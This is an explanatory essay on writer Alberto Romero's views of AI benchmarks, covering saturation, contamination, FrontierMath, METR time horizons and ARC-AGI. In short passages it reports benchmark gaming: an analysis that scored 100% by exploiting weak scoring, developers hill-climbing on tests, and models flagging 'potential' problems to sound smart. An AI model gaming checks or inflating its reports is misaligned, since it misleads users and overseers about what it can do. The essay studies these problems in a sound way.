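# Alberto Romero on AI benchmarks and the measurement of AI progress

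## Who is Alberto Romero, and why does he say most benchmarks stop working?

Alberto Romero is a freelance writer and the author of The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that explains artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers. He studied aerospace engineering. He also has three years' experience as a machine-learning engineer, according to the Data Stand-UP! podcast episode *Alberto Romero · Cambrian-AI Research // Bedrock @ LAPIPA_Studios*. On the newsletter's About page, he calls himself "a writer who once tried to be an engineer". He explained in the launch post that he started the newsletter because his friends and family knew little or nothing about AI.

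In The Algorithmic Bridge's *The World Must Reconcile AI Skepticism and AI Optimism*, Romero argues that AI moves too fast and too unpredictably for anyone to hold a single fixed stance on all of it. He thinks AI could well do more harm than good on its current course, but he also counts it among the best quests humanity has embarked on. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *10 Controversial Things I Believe About AI*, he says he hovers over a topic until he understands the distinct points of view, which means he never gets very close to any of them. He still doubts whether the public gets an accurate picture of what AI achieves, and much of that picture comes from benchmarks.

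### How a benchmark works, and how it fails

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The tester gives each model the same questions, checks the answers against a key and reports the percentage correct. Because the questions stay the same, anyone can compare this year's model with last year's. But the questions can become too easy, or they can leak.

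A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, getting 29 of the 30 questions right. A far better mathematician than o3 could have got only one more right, so AIME scores could no longer distinguish the two.

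Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. A model trained on an old exam and its solutions can recall answers it could not have worked out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned that Astra might have already seen those flaws, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not account for the whole drop.

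### GPQA and the arrival of o3

Romero's posts show how a benchmark becomes less useful. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be "Google-proof", so that clever non-experts would fail even with a search engine. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right and skilled non-experts 34%, according to the GPQA paper as quoted by the blog From the New World. Romero (2024), in *PhDs Fail This 5th-Grade Riddle! Can You Solve It?*, called it "the hardest reasoning benchmark". The two best models in June 2024, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, had just passed 50%. After looking at a dozen of the questions, he estimated that he would score about zero. The same two models failed a picture puzzle that he thought an average fifth-grader could solve. The rest of his explanation is behind the newsletter's paywall.

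Six months later, he quoted his June sentence in *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future*, a post he wrote for The Algorithmic Bridge on the day of OpenAI's announcement. He put o3's result of 87.7% next to it and, for comparison, gave 70% as the average for people with PhDs answering in their own field.

In the same post, Romero still listed GPQA among the most important benchmarks of the moment, and later evidence supports him. Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and builds its own tests. He said on Epoch AI's podcast that GPQA was only really saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after its creation. That is a long time for a benchmark, since the podcast's host said most last months and really good ones last a year or two.

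By May 2026, Epoch AI was calling GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). OpenAI's September figures support this, with six recent models from three companies all scoring between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the version of the test that Romero cited for o3. The same six range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and the lowest scorer there has the second-highest GPQA score. GPQA no longer shows how much the models differ.

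Some critics doubt that the benchmark ever measured what people thought it did. *From the New World* objects to the label "reasoning benchmark" and argues that a high score mostly shows very good information retrieval. Romero had used that label in June without questioning it.

Mathematics tests stopped working sooner. In the o3 post, Romero declared the AIME, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems) saturated, with top scores well above 90%. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that o3 often misses just one AIME question. Romero found this impressive but also "nothing", because the exam could no longer reflect how good the model was.

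Models still had room to improve on coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real problems from software projects, o3 scored 71.7%, against 51.8% for the next best model in Romero's comparison. o3's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was 2727, which put it among the best 200 human competitors and above OpenAI's chief scientist.

### Why FrontierMath looked different

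If a test stops being useful once models reach the top scores, the obvious remedy is a much harder test. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced Epoch AI's attempt at one in November 2024, with hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians and covering most branches of mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored below 2%.

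Romero valued FrontierMath for its difficulty and because its problems were unpublished, "so no contamination", in his words. He also valued that a computer could check the solutions, and he called the test "guessproof".

A model reasons about the problem, running small programs as it goes, and then submits a short piece of code that returns its final answer, often a whole number. The answer earns one point if it is right and none otherwise, and no human has to read the reasoning. Guessing is very unlikely to work because the answers are so specific. One of the public sample problems, in a wording that Epoch later corrected, had the answer 281718171540. By contrast, random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options, such as GPQA, gets about a quarter of the questions right.

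Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, had expected the hardest problems to resist AI for several years. Within six weeks OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. Romero answered Tao with a joke ("Hold my beer") and wrote that this was not a 20% improvement but a 1200% one. The arithmetic is roughly right, since 25.2 is over twelve times the earlier score of 2, but the two figures are measured differently. The "20%" is o3's lead on SWE-bench in percentage points. Measured the same way, the FrontierMath gain is about 23 points, which is similar in size. It is more telling that o3 made this gain on a test where earlier models could do almost nothing.

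Romero is openly enthusiastic in the post, calling o3 "a miracle" and ending by telling readers to "update everything you think you know about AI". But he is also cautious. He stresses that OpenAI had announced the model without releasing it, and says everyone should wait to see how it does in the real world. He also notes in a footnote that OpenAI now gave an older model's SWE-bench score as 48.9%, after publishing 41% earlier.

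Three days later, in *8 Insights to Make Sense of OpenAI o3*, Romero (2024) said he had felt similar surprise only twice before, at AlphaGo in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020. He warned that nobody could know whether the demonstration was faithful until outsiders had tested the model, and he asked readers whether benchmarks reflect what they are supposed to measure. One of the eight headings is "Benchmarks are imperfect metrics for room readers", but the argument under it is behind the paywall.

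### Who had the answers

In January 2025 the "no contamination" point came into question. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and that Epoch had not disclosed this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. A contractor for Epoch had complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote problems for the test did not know OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised.

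The public already knew of a partnership by then, and Romero himself had written that Epoch made the test "in collaboration with OpenAI", but the terms were new. Epoch AI stated in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and could see both problems and solutions except for a holdout set, a portion of the test whose answers the developer never receives. This set was to have 50 problems, and Epoch was still finalising it a month after o3's score had been reported worldwide. Besiroglu wrote in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the two sides had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the material for training.

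So Romero's inference was too quick. Keeping problems off the internet protects against a model accidentally picking up the answers from the web, but not against a developer who already has the file. Nothing in these disclosures shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a company that can check its own answers could inflate its score without training on them, by trying several versions of a model and keeping whichever does best.

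Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's test of o3 either, and its own results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives some possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness (the software that controls a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test), allowed more computing time, or run a different selection of problems.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* provides better evidence, though from a later model. It compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on problems Epoch had held back. A model that had memorised answers should do worse on the held-back problems. On the core set GPT-5.4 Pro did, scoring 42% on those problems and 52% on the rest. On a newer and harder set it did better on the held-back problems, scoring 55% against 25%. Neither difference is statistically significant. These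 results count against large-scale memorising by GPT-5.4 Pro, but the harder set has only 48 problems, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. They also cannot settle what happened with o3.

The other two virtues on Romero's list, automatic checking and being "guessproof", also need qualifying. Automatic checking depends on a correct answer key, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors probably lowered scores more than they raised them, since a wrong key marks a right answer as wrong. The problems resist blind guessing, but a model can still reach a correct number without doing the intended mathematics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, a mathematician who contributed problems, accepted two early AI solutions as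 valid but noted that both relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

### The harder tier

The newer set in the GPT-5.4 comparison was Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025 because reasoning models were already making progress on the first three tiers. It had 50 research-level problems, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent a few weeks on a question with a checkable answer. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

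The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the QbitAI reporter henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, puts it at 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini, though the test is so small that a single problem is worth two points. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, which was Pantone's, and this time he judged the solution to be close to his own. Epoch declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after launch.

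The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test, because the June 2026 revision corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The revision cannot explain a rise of this size, and contamination can't easily explain it either. A score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Before the revision, OpenAI had no access to 20 of the private problems. Even if those 20 included all seven removed problems and the one Astra missed, Astra solved at least 12 that OpenAI had never been given, assuming Epoch still withholds the same problems from OpenAI.

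Tier 4 has therefore become saturated, as the AIME did, and can no longer rank the next models. This fits Romero's account of how benchmarks stop working. Burnham disputes only the pessimism that often comes with that account. He says that saturation is not a problem, and that even a benchmark that models max out on the day of its release is useful, because it ties a vague impression of progress to a definite set of tasks.

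Epoch has turned to questions without a known answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, so there is no answer key to leak and a model can't get credit by guessing the right number. Astra solved two of the problems with a budget of $300 for each.

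## Do higher scores mean that a model is more useful?

A model can score well on a new, secret and difficult test and still be little help with real work. Romero discussed this problem in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, published in April 2025, four months after his enthusiastic posts on o3. He was responding to an essay by Dean Valentine, a software founder who had found that new models kept scoring higher on benchmarks but barely improved his company's work. Romero took the report seriously partly because nobody could easily label Valentine a sceptic or a pessimist.

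### What Valentine's company found

In June 2024, Valentine and three friends began building a tool that uses language models to search large codebases for security flaws. He described the experience in *On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025), which spread widely after he reposted it on LessWrong as *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*.

Valentine's company was less than three months old when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His team swapped it in for GPT-4o, and the scores on their internal tests rose so much that the tests began to saturate. He then tried nearly every major release billed as an improvement. Two later versions of Claude helped a little, the second less than the first. No other model made a significant difference to the internal tests or to his developers' ability to find new bugs. That includes OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step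 by step before they answer. Most of the other founders he spoke to, in different industries, had seen the same thing.

Valentine considers security work a good test of general ability because it requires things that public benchmarks don't test. The model has to navigate more code than it can read at once, work out what the program is meant to protect, and understand the program well enough to see where the protection fails.

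His evidence is thin, though. He published no scores, and he later edited the essay because he felt its wording exaggerated his trouble with the newer models. A LessWrong commenter who works on the same problem had seen the same pattern, but added that their team had not yet seriously adapted its prompts to OpenAI's reasoning models. The software around the models may therefore explain some of the missing progress.

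Valentine considers three explanations: the companies are cheating, the benchmarks don't track usefulness, or the models are capable enough but have learned the wrong habits. He illustrates the third with his own product, where models are told to report only flaws that affect software in active use. They followed this instruction sporadically and kept reporting "potential" problems. He suspects that training has taught them to sound smart in conversation, and people who want to sound smart would also rather point out possible problems than confirm that everything looks fine. Someone chatting with a model can ignore a false alarm, but false alarms accumulate in a product that feeds one model's output into the next step.

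### Performance and competence

Romero thinks the problem "goes deeper" and has lasted longer than Valentine's essay suggests. He distinguishes performance, a model's score on given tasks, from competence, the underlying ability that people take the score to show. Companies report performance, but in the official story it counts as competence, to the point that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is promised within two years.

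Valentine explains why a model with higher scores may not be more useful, even though the same inference is usually reasonable for people. A high IQ score helps predict job performance because people don't train for IQ tests and evolution didn't shape the brain to pass them. Developers, by contrast, build their models with benchmarks in mind. Most benchmarks also resemble exams, with self-contained puzzles and short solutions, whereas a job often depends on remembering something from half an hour ago.

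Romero argues that even if a model's best performance reaches superintelligence, the progress may be an illusion that comes from being bad at evaluating AI if the model still fails at the same easy tasks. When he made this argument, the top models had just done terribly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy.

This argument works better for general intelligence than for usefulness. A system that fails at things a child can do is not general, however well it does elsewhere. But a programmer can still benefit from a model that miscounts the objects in a photograph. Failures on easy tasks matter for usefulness when those tasks are part of the job and nobody is there to catch the mistakes.

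Romero doesn't go as far as saying that models can't reason. "The jury is still out", he writes, and saturating one more benchmark won't fix the flaws he sees.

### Inflated scores without fraud

Romero is less inclined than Valentine to blame cheating. Valentine points out that high scores bring investment, talent and prestige, and that nobody has ever been sued for training on a test and reporting the result. He guesses that cheating explains part of the gap. Romero agrees that companies may have strong incentives to inflate scores in ways they can present as legitimate, but he thinks their incentives to avoid fraud are even stronger. He would not attribute the gap to cheating without "explicit evidence". He says that another of Valentine's explanations "hits the nail on the head", but his discussion of it is behind the paywall.

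A Google DeepMind employee's account supports the idea that scores can be inflated without fraud. In the discussion under *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, the employee described looking into an allegation that test data had got into the company's training data. The employee was confident that the company tries hard to keep it out, but papers and blog posts quote test questions without marking them, so some benchmarks may well be contaminated anyway. The employee also admitted that the company "hill climbs" on notable benchmarks, which means that it keeps making changes that raise the score. This can fit a model too closely to a test even if no answers leak. The employee further admitted that benchmarks have mostly stopped predicting usefulness. The employee has an obvious interest in denying fraud, but not in making these admissions.

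Coding tests have a similar problem. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes memorisation as a known major problem for SWE-bench, whose "Verified" version o3 had done so well on. It also cites an analysis that scored 100% on several major benchmarks without solving any of the tasks, usually by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

Still, contamination can't explain all the progress of that period. Another LessWrong commenter pointed to Kagi, a search company that tests models on questions it keeps offline. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 69% on Kagi's test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53%, compared with 44% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models were better at short, self-contained questions, which fits Valentine's suspicion that such questions are the wrong thing to measure.

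*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) later tested for memorisation by giving 21 models several wordings of the same questions. Models that had mainly memorised the published wording should do better on it than on the alternatives, but it gave no systematic advantage on any of the benchmarks. A model might still recognise a memorised problem in a new wording, so this result is evidence against only the crudest kind of contamination.

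The same experiment showed that a high score can depend on wording. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test that Romero had declared saturated in 2024, the median model got 94% right. But 18% of its correct answers became wrong under at least one other wording, and for the worst model the figure was 82%. And 64% of the median model's wrong answers became right under at least one other wording, so a single score can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

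### Can models solve only familiar problems?

Part of Romero's case comes from mathematics. *AI Is Learning to Reason. Humans May Be Holding It Back* (2025) retells the experience of Daniel Litt, a mathematician who wrote a problem for FrontierMath. Litt thought the problem was far beyond existing models, but o3 solved it. He had expected it to be hard because he thought a solver would need to know four obscure facts and how to prove them. But a model trained on much of the internet knows obscure facts, and it can reach the answer without the proofs.

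Litt concluded that reasoning models were close to being very useful for the routine part of mathematical research, which he put at 90%. The rest consists of finding new ideas and understanding things that nobody has understood well. He considers this the important part, and thought it less clear how to train a model for it. Romero argues more broadly that models can solve a new problem if it has a "shape" they have seen before, but can't think from first principles. He also connects this conclusion with François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI.

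Mathematical results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a version of the more general Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These results could not have been in the training data because nobody had found them yet.

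The Riemann hypothesis is hard to count as a familiar problem, because mathematicians had failed to settle it for over a century and a half. A defender of Romero could reply that the proofs combine known techniques, but mathematicians knew those techniques too. If even this problem counts as familiar, it is hard to think of one that wouldn't. Romero also offers no way to tell which problems are familiar before a model solves them.

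Litt's distinction holds up better, because he said only that new ideas are rare and that training for them is difficult. Romero's forecast was also conditional. He wrote that AI would not cross the gap "unless we let it go", meaning unless we let models learn with less human guidance, as AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself. He thought DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a lesser-known counterpart to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, might be a step in that direction, but the paywall cuts off his explanation.

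### The GPT-5 forecast

In *GPT-5*, published in August 2025 just before OpenAI released the model of that name, Romero used the idea of ceiling and floor to predict how the model would perform. He stressed that he had not tried it. He expected the model to be good and the public to be unfairly disappointed. The ceiling would rise, but in areas that most people can't check for themselves, such as advanced mathematics. The floor would show "an embarrassing lack of updates". The model would still make things up too often, it would fail as an agent on unusual cases, and its benchmark results would not carry over to equivalent real tasks. Most attempts to build it into a company's work would fail because it was unreliable.

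He also blamed the "impossible expectations" GPT-5 faced on constant hype from the AI community, and from OpenAI in particular.

In the same post, Romero criticises how OpenAI announced its result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, though he does not dispute the score. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. By Romero's account, the organisers had asked AI companies to keep quiet until the checking and the ceremony were finished, but OpenAI, unlike Google DeepMind, didn't wait. He asked whether it was too cynical to think that OpenAI had put marketing before good manners. He also notes that OpenAI was not officially in touch with the organisers, which leaves some doubt about what it had been told.

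The forecast was only moderately accurate. Ten days after the release, Romero wrote almost the opposite about GPT-5, saying that it had a higher floor, because it made things up less, but hardly a higher ceiling. A month later, the ceiling impressed him again. *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human Coders* (Romero, 2025) reported that OpenAI's models had solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 produced the solutions to 11 of the problems, although an unreleased model chose which solutions to submit. Romero called the result a breakthrough, but repeated that without a rising floor "you have no AGI".

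His view of expectations was better supported. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without any very large jump. GPT-5 was roughly on trend, so anyone expecting a leap was bound to be disappointed.

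### How low is the floor?

When Romero wrote his forecast, he had little systematic evidence about the floor. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tries to measure it directly. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One example is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The original question in each group was included only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

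The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. One weaker model fell to 18.6%, although it could solve nearly everything when one success was enough.

Some of this drop is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But errors add up in the same way for a user who gives the model a repetitive job. A more serious limitation is that the researchers looked for tasks that models had failed, so the results can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

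Even so, Romero was right that a model with a high score can still be unreliable on simple questions, though if he expected this not to improve, he was wrong. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, so models are now much more dependable on simple questions in text. Results on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions in text, also suggest this. Its website gives a human baseline of 83.7%, from only nine people, and the statement there that this beats every model is now crossed out.

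### From test tasks to real work

Valentine's field has changed as well. A reader asked under his essay whether things were different since Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. Someone replied that they were "completely different" and that their team was finding "crazy" vulnerabilities with OpenAI's latest coding models.

METR's time horizons are a broader measure and express a score in hours of human work, but they may not answer Romero's objection. In January 2026, one of the main METR researchers behind the original study warned that a five-hour horizon does not mean people can hand over any shorter task, because the model fails half the time and some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software.

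The measurements are imprecise too. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The next version reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the models had nearly saturated METR's tasks, so METR added longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that the improvement is getting harder to measure.

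For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures from actual work by the coding agents that its own researchers use. In October 2026, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

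On METR's tests in early 2026, a leading model could already succeed half the time at tasks of roughly 12 hours. In OpenAI's offices that October, the agents succeeded slightly less than half the time at tasks of two to four hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, whereas a researcher's task usually depends on a project already under way, and OpenAI counts only tasks that needed no help. But tests and jobs differ in these same ways, and the differences seem to make the tasks that agents can complete considerably shorter. Valentine and Romero described this gap. Yet the share of unaided work also doubled in seven months, so usefulness did rise along with scores.

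OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, and its researchers choose what to give the agents. The figures could overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that agents handle well, or understate it if they began assigning harder ones. Success rates also vary widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Even successful agents often need supervision. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

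Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on checkable tasks by rewarding it for each correct answer, which is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. Benchmarks favour checkable tasks for the same practical reason, so they tend to measure the work that models learn most easily.

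In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That would make the models very useful to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate. The remaining evidence includes Anthropic's faster rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from benchmark scores.

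## Why did Romero trust ARC-AGI, and what happened to it?

ARC-AGI, the benchmark Romero trusted most, is a series of puzzles and games that require almost no expertise, whereas developers usually make a benchmark harder by requiring more, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. François Chollet began the series in 2019 to test fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently, rather than the ability to apply stored knowledge. He meant the tasks to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs the series, which has had three versions.

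### From grids to games

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid has green outlines on a black background, and in the second any area the green encloses has turned yellow. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next. People need about 30 seconds for an average task, according to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

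ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires the solver to combine several steps or interpret symbols. For example, a small legend might give one colour to shapes with one hole and another to shapes with two, and the solver has to recolour the larger shapes elsewhere in the grid by counting their holes. These tasks take people about five minutes.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few controls, and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. In one game, one button turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the goal is to reproduce a small picture in the corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the effect of both buttons by its sixth move, but never connected them with the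 picture and scored zero. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game finished it.

The score depends on how few moves a player needs. For each completed level, the formula is

S = (h ÷ a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline, the number taken by the median player among those who completed the level. A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for the level, and one that needs twice the baseline gets 25%. Squaring the ratio punishes trial and error. A very efficient model can earn up to 115% on a level, which makes up for a slower one elsewhere in the game.

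An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes the first four of five gets at most 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time.

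ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and withheld the rest. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 "semi-private" games, which are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### "My priors won't survive"

In a December 2024 post on o3 in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero called ARC-AGI-1 "closer to the perfect benchmark" than the better-known tests. Most people could easily solve its tasks and almost anyone could check an answer, yet even the most advanced models seemed unable to solve them, with GPT-4o reaching at most 5%. He wanted to know why a model that answered PhD-level questions on quantum mechanics failed a puzzle that a fifth-grader could solve, and the other benchmarks would never have led him to ask.

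Romero's last reason applied more to language models than to AI in general. According to Chollet, simple programs that try large numbers of possible rules could have scored up to 50% years earlier.

Then o3 scored 87.5%. Romero wrote that "my priors won't survive this reckoning" and that the last bastions against AI seemed to be falling one by one. He was more careful in his footnotes, explaining in one that Chollet did not consider the benchmark beaten, because o3 had taken the public test instead of the private one and the prize required 85% at no more than $0.10 of computing per task.

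The footnote is wrong about the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 87.5% on 100 semi-private tasks and 91.5% on the public tasks. But Romero was right to draw attention to the cost. o3 used 172 times as much computing power to reach 87.5% as it did in its cheaper run, at an estimated $4,560 per task. The cheaper run stayed within the $10,000 limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard and scored 75.7%. Even that run cost about $26 per task, while ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 per task.

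The result was also weaker evidence of fluid intelligence than it looked. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the model ARC Prize had tested. Romero had said he would wait for the release before judging, and the difference between the models was a good reason to wait.

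### A headache that went away

Top models scored low again on ARC-AGI-2. In *Weekly Top Picks #105* (April 2025), Romero wrote that it gave them a problem "they won't fix with more compute and memorization". Later that month, the released version of o3 scored 3% on it, while people averaged 60%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Romero gave these low scores as one reason not to expect AGI within two years. In August he predicted that GPT-5 would not solve ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, which was then available as a preview. He was right, and even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.2% on the full ARC-AGI-3 the following March.

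But by July 2026 GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize suspects something close to memorisation helped. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in that style would still be unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize believes this happened with both grid versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not the developers intended it.

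ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Gemini had therefore almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training, but we can't tell from this how much that exposure raised its score.

Training on similar puzzles is not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-2, at least for a small model. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a top score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition. The winning team had trained a small model on artificial puzzles and let it keep learning during the test.

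### What does 7.8% mean?

Romero returned to the subject on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Its largest version, Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Romero called this "scandalously bad and scandalously good". The score was bad because Sol could work on open mathematical problems but "solves fewer than 1 in 10 games" that he and his readers could beat. It was good because GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months earlier.

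A model that finished every level of every game but took about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score 7.8%, so the score is not the share of games solved. Romero's count was still probably right. Sol was the first leading model that ARC Prize had verified as solving any game, and it appears to have solved one of the 25 public ones.

Romero was wrong that people "reliably score >90%". ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in only 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game succeeded. OpenAI later estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. Sol scored 13.3% on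 those public games, so it was well behind the average person, but by much less than Romero thought.

### The snowy road and the definition of AGI

Romero explains fluid intelligence with the example of someone driving on a dark, snowy road in Ontario when a large shape appears ahead. The driver has never been to Ontario or driven in so much snow, and can't tell whether the shape is a tree, a moose or a bear, but still brakes and turns around or steers past it. Romero thinks AI still struggles with problems like this, which don't resemble anything in its training data.

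The example is less clear than he suggests, because the driver already knows how to brake and that hitting large objects is dangerous. In his account of o3, Chollet wrote that adapting to something new takes both stored knowledge and the ability to recombine it, and the driver has plenty of both. ARC-AGI-3 isolates the ability to recombine knowledge better than driving does. Its games avoid words and familiar symbols and use only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry, so a player can't get far on knowledge alone.

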